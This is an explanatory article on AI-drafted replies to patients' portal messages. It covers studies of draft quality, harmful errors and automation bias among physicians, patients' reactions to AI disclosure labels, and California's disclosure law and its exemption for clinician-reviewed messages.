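Physicians who compared GPT-4's drafts with colleagues' replies, without knowing which was which, rated the information in both about the same. A small share of drafts still contained errors that could have seriously harmed a patient, and in a simulation most primary care physicians left such errors uncorrected. Most health systems using the feature in 2024 did not tell patients about the AI. California now requires disclosure but exempts messages that a licensed clinician has reviewed.

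### How physicians rated the drafts

Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, studied NYU Langone's version of the feature while staff were answering messages without seeing its drafts. Sixteen primary care physicians then made 344 assessments, each of a single reply shown with the patient's message. GPT-4 had drafted the reply in 175 assessments, and a physician, nurse or other staff member had written it in the other 169.

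| Measure | GPT-4 drafts | Human replies | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information quality (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.41 | No |
| Communication style (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 3.38 | Yes |
| Better than starting from a blank page | 69% | 65% | No |
| Average length in words | 91 | 65 | No |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.1 | 6.5 | Yes |

The information score combined accuracy, completeness and relevance. Among replies with low information scores, physicians called 24 of 39 human replies incomplete, compared with 11 of 33 GPT-4 drafts. They called 10 of those 33 drafts irrelevant, compared with 5 of the 39 human replies. Among replies with poor style scores, they objected to the tone of 18 of 40 human replies and 3 of 27 drafts. Their usual complaint about the drafts was wordiness. In a few comments, they raised the more serious problem that GPT-4 had not treated an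 urgent message as urgent.

Patients who struggle to read English or know little about medicine could have trouble with the drafts' higher reading level. Physicians may not notice, because text at an eighth-grade level is easy for them.

The similar information scores are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. Small and colleagues excluded about a third of the messages they screened because judging the reply required outside facts, such as a laboratory value or the name of a medicine. GPT-4's partial view of the record is most likely to cause mistakes in replies to those messages. The physicians also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.11 for information quality and 0.01 for whether a draft was usable.

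### Epic's drafts and a hospital's own

*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, from October 2026, suggests that Epic's drafts have fallen behind those a hospital can produce with its own system. Six clinicians at the Mayo Clinic rated drafts for 51 messages from early 2026 without knowing which system had produced them. One set came from Epic and two came from systems built at Mayo. In Mayo's systems, one model searches the patient's Epic record and the department's radiation database, and a second model, either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the reply.

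Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 4.27 for the GPT-4.1 system and 4.39 for the Gemini one. The clinicians thought about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of the other systems' drafts. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness.

Epic's drafts also became less complete as messages got harder. Their completeness score fell by 0.26 for each point of difficulty on a five-point scale, or about one point between the easiest and hardest messages. The scores of Mayo's systems barely changed. Their access to more of the record would explain the difference well, but the systems also differed in their models and prompts, so the study can't isolate the cause.

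The test suited Mayo's systems because the researchers chose messages that needed clinical interpretation and left out simple administrative requests, which Epic's drafts may handle well. They had also tried several models and prompts for their own systems beforehand. The researchers did not time the editing, and a clinician would still have to check a draft that looks finished. They did not establish that any of the three systems was clinically safe.

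### Drafts that could cause harm

The most widely quoted figure on harm comes from *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4 outside Epic. GPT-4 wrote a medical history and a question for each of 100 invented cancer patients, and an oncologist corrected them. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each question. Six radiation oncologists in Boston each wrote 26 replies themselves and later edited 26 drafts, which gave 156 assessments of drafts.

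In the 2023 preprint *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, two oncologists assessed each of 56 drafts and one assessed each of another 44, for a total of 156 assessments. In 91 assessments (58%), the oncologist found the draft acceptable without edits. If the draft went out unedited, the oncologist saw a risk of severe harm in 11 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%).

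Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was or failed to make the urgency clear to the patient. Errors of medical knowledge were less of a problem. A model that does very well on medical exams can therefore still draft a calm, informative reply to a patient who should go to hospital immediately.

The 7.1% could be too high or too low for Epic's drafts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Critics bristle over creating MyChart messages with AI* reports that an Epic research and development leader told The New York Times the company had built in guardrails against clinical advice. These should prevent some dangerous replies. But in the study, GPT-4 received a clear summary of each invented patient's diagnosis, treatments and medicines, while Epic's prompt may lack a crucial fact.

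Sometimes the fault is a missing question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives an example from Seegmiller and colleagues' study of other models' drafts. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft attributed the nausea to the drug and suggested adjusting her diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. Nothing in the draft looked wrong, so a reader checking only for false statements would probably have let it pass.

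### When the draft changes the advice

Chen and colleagues also found that the drafts influenced what physicians told patients. The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, while GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words and still averaged 160 after the oncologists edited them.

Two physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. The oncologists' own replies more often contained direct action, such as telling the patient to come in or promising to order a test. The edited drafts contained more patient education, advice on self-care and plans for what to do if things got worse. The content of the edited drafts clearly differed from that of the oncologists' own replies, but not measurably from that of the unedited drafts.

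The oncologists made larger changes to the drafts they considered harmful, and they often added phrases such as "to come in". They still seemed less likely to recommend urgent care when they started from a draft, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

Pairs of oncologists who answered the same message also agreed more on content when they had drafts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Chen and colleagues suspect that the oncologists adopted GPT-4's assessment of the patient instead of using GPT-4 to phrase their own. More consistent advice is good for patients if the draft is right, but if it is wrong, two physicians who have both read it are more likely to make the same mistake, which makes a second opinion less useful.

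The instructions may have exaggerated the effect. The researchers asked the oncologists to edit each draft until it was acceptable, a lower standard than matching what they would have written themselves. In Epic, they could also have started with a blank reply. More education is not a defect in itself, since a 34-word answer can leave a cancer patient with many unanswered questions.

### Errors that physicians missed

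In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch errors in AI drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 simulated patient messages with AI drafts to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics describes in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

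One message concerned a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. It can kill within days and needs emergency treatment. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem. The other faulty drafts had a typo in a medicine's name, gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, or missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

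Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error or did not correct it sufficiently, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Only one physician fixed all four errors. For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent it unedited. By subtraction, another four to eight edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits to monitor safety could therefore easily be misled, because an edit does not necessarily mean that the physician checked the draft for errors.

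Afterwards 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

Biro and colleagues attribute the misses partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A physician who sees a plausible draft before forming their own answer may read the patient's message for signs that the draft fits. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were sound, which made this worse because each sound draft gave the physicians a little more reason to relax before the next. Administrators have described the feature as low-risk because a clinician reads every draft. Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, said this "goes against about 50 years of research", as quoted in MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors*.

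All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without a draft, though some surely would have. The physicians also did not know these patients, and nobody would be harmed if they hurried.

### Is low use a safeguard?

In live pilots, clinicians have left most drafts unused and edited nearly all the others. In the Wisconsin study, only 2.6% of drafts reached patients with little or no editing, according to Hu and colleagues. This is far below the 35% to 45% in the simulation, where physicians were asked to review drafts, not to decide whether to use them. Clinicians probably also choose drafts for simpler messages, where a dangerous mistake is less likely.

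So the simulation's miss rate is better evidence of what happens once a clinician has decided to work from a faulty draft, and a poor estimate of how many errors reach real patients. Even a small percentage matters at Epic's scale. If the Wisconsin rate had applied to the million drafts Epic's system produced each month in 2024, clinicians would have sent about 26,000 a month almost as GPT-4 wrote them.

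Low use of the drafts also limits how many errors reach patients, but hospitals want better drafts so that clinicians will use more of them. Better models should make fewer errors, but clinicians who rarely find a mistake will probably check less carefully, so a larger share of the remaining errors could reach patients.

### What health systems tell patients

UC San Diego has labelled its AI-assisted replies from the start. In June 2023, the planned label described a message as "automatically generated and reviewed by a physician", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UC San Diego Health rolls out GPT-4 to EHRs*. The later wording is "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name, according to the same publication's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*.

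The label doesn't mention AI, so a patient could think it refers to an ordinary template. The software adds the label automatically, so replies sent unchanged are presumably also labeled as edited by the physician.

UC San Diego's committee on AI debated whether AI-assisted replies needed a label, because clinicians already use other shortcuts without announcing them and mentioning AI might worry patients. It concluded that these replies might differ noticeably from a doctor's usual style and make patients doubt that they were authentic. *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale, 2025) said that hundreds of institutions had since adopted the tool without clear guidelines on telling patients, and asked professional organisations to help write some.

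In 2024, NYU Langone, UW Health and Stanford were among the health systems that did not tell patients when AI had drafted a reply. Brian Patterson of UW Health worried that clinicians might treat a disclaimer as an excuse to send drafts without checking them properly. Paul Testa of NYU Langone thought a disclaimer could make the advice seem less valuable, even when the patient's own doctor had endorsed it.

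### How patients react to a label

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested the effect of disclosure on 1,455 members of Duke University Health System's patient advisory committee. The respondents read replies to three invented messages: a request for a refill, a question about a side effect, and one about a scan that might show cancer. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written each reply. The researchers attributed it to a human, attributed it to AI or said nothing about its author, regardless of who had written it.

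Respondents rated the AI replies 0.30 points higher than the human ones on a five-point satisfaction scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. When told that AI had written a reply, they were 0.13 points less satisfied than when told a human had, and 0.09 points less satisfied than when told nothing. The effect of disclosure did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the message.

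The effects of the real author and the stated author can be roughly added together, since the researchers found no interaction between them. An AI reply with an AI label would therefore score about 0.2 points higher than a physician's reply with no label. Anand Chowdhury, a co-author, concluded in Healio's *Reassuring findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) that health systems will not alienate patients by disclosing AI use.

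That is probably right for patients like these, who were mostly well educated and had a median age of 57. The preference for AI replies is less certain, because the study compared only six replies, one by a physician and one by GPT-3.5 to each of three messages. Two physicians had checked the AI replies for accuracy, so the respondents were not judging replies with the kind of error that Biro and colleagues planted.

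In a follow-up survey, the most popular of five labels was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." A third of respondents ranked it first. Like UC San Diego's label, it doesn't use the term AI. It also presents the doctor as the main writer, which would overstate the doctor's role if they had barely changed the draft.

### Should patients be told?

A loss of about a tenth of a point in satisfaction is a weak reason to keep patients uninformed. Cavalier and colleagues argue that the source of medical information is relevant to a patient's care, and that hiding it would add to the power clinicians already have over patients. Patients can't reliably tell who wrote a reply. In a study of 392 laypeople that Hu and colleagues summarise, respondents were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A patient who knows that software wrote part of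 a message may be quicker to question a sentence that doesn't fit.

Patterson's worry about careless checking is harder to dismiss, and these studies did not test it. But physicians can become careless without a label, so leaving it off does not ensure a proper review. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues cite, argues that a bare notice means little to patients, while a full account of the technology and its risks may overwhelm them. This is a good argument for a better label, perhaps with a way to ask the clinician about it, but a less convincing one for not telling patients at all.

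### California's law and its exemption

California's AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the Journal of Medical Regulation's *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). Under the official text, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include

- a disclaimer that generative AI produced the message, which in letters and emails must appear prominently at the beginning;
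- clear instructions for contacting a human.

California's law doesn't require a disclaimer on messages about scheduling, billing and other clerical matters, or on any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed". Providers normally read and review Epic's drafts before sending them, so California's health systems can send most AI-assisted replies without a label, and UC San Diego's disclosure goes further than the law requires. A clinic would need the disclaimer if, for example, an unlicensed employee sent a draft about a patient's symptoms that no licensed clinician had read.

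The law doesn't define "read and reviewed". A physician who read the draft about stomach viruses, missed the ketoacidosis and sent it unchanged would probably qualify for the exemption. The patient's family would then get an incorrect answer with no indication that software had written it.

AB 1979, a bill before California's legislature in 2026, addressed the quality of clinicians' review. The version of 23 April, as described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), would require health facilities and practices to ensure that a licensed professional exercises "independent professional judgment" when approving a clinical decision based on an AI system's output. Clinical decisions would include educating patients about their health problems, so the bill could cover many portal replies. The California Nurses Association sponsored it. The board listed Epic among the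 opponents in its May analysis but noted that the latest amendments might have changed the list. Clinics could find it hard to prove that a physician exercised independent judgment when the physician sent a draft unchanged.
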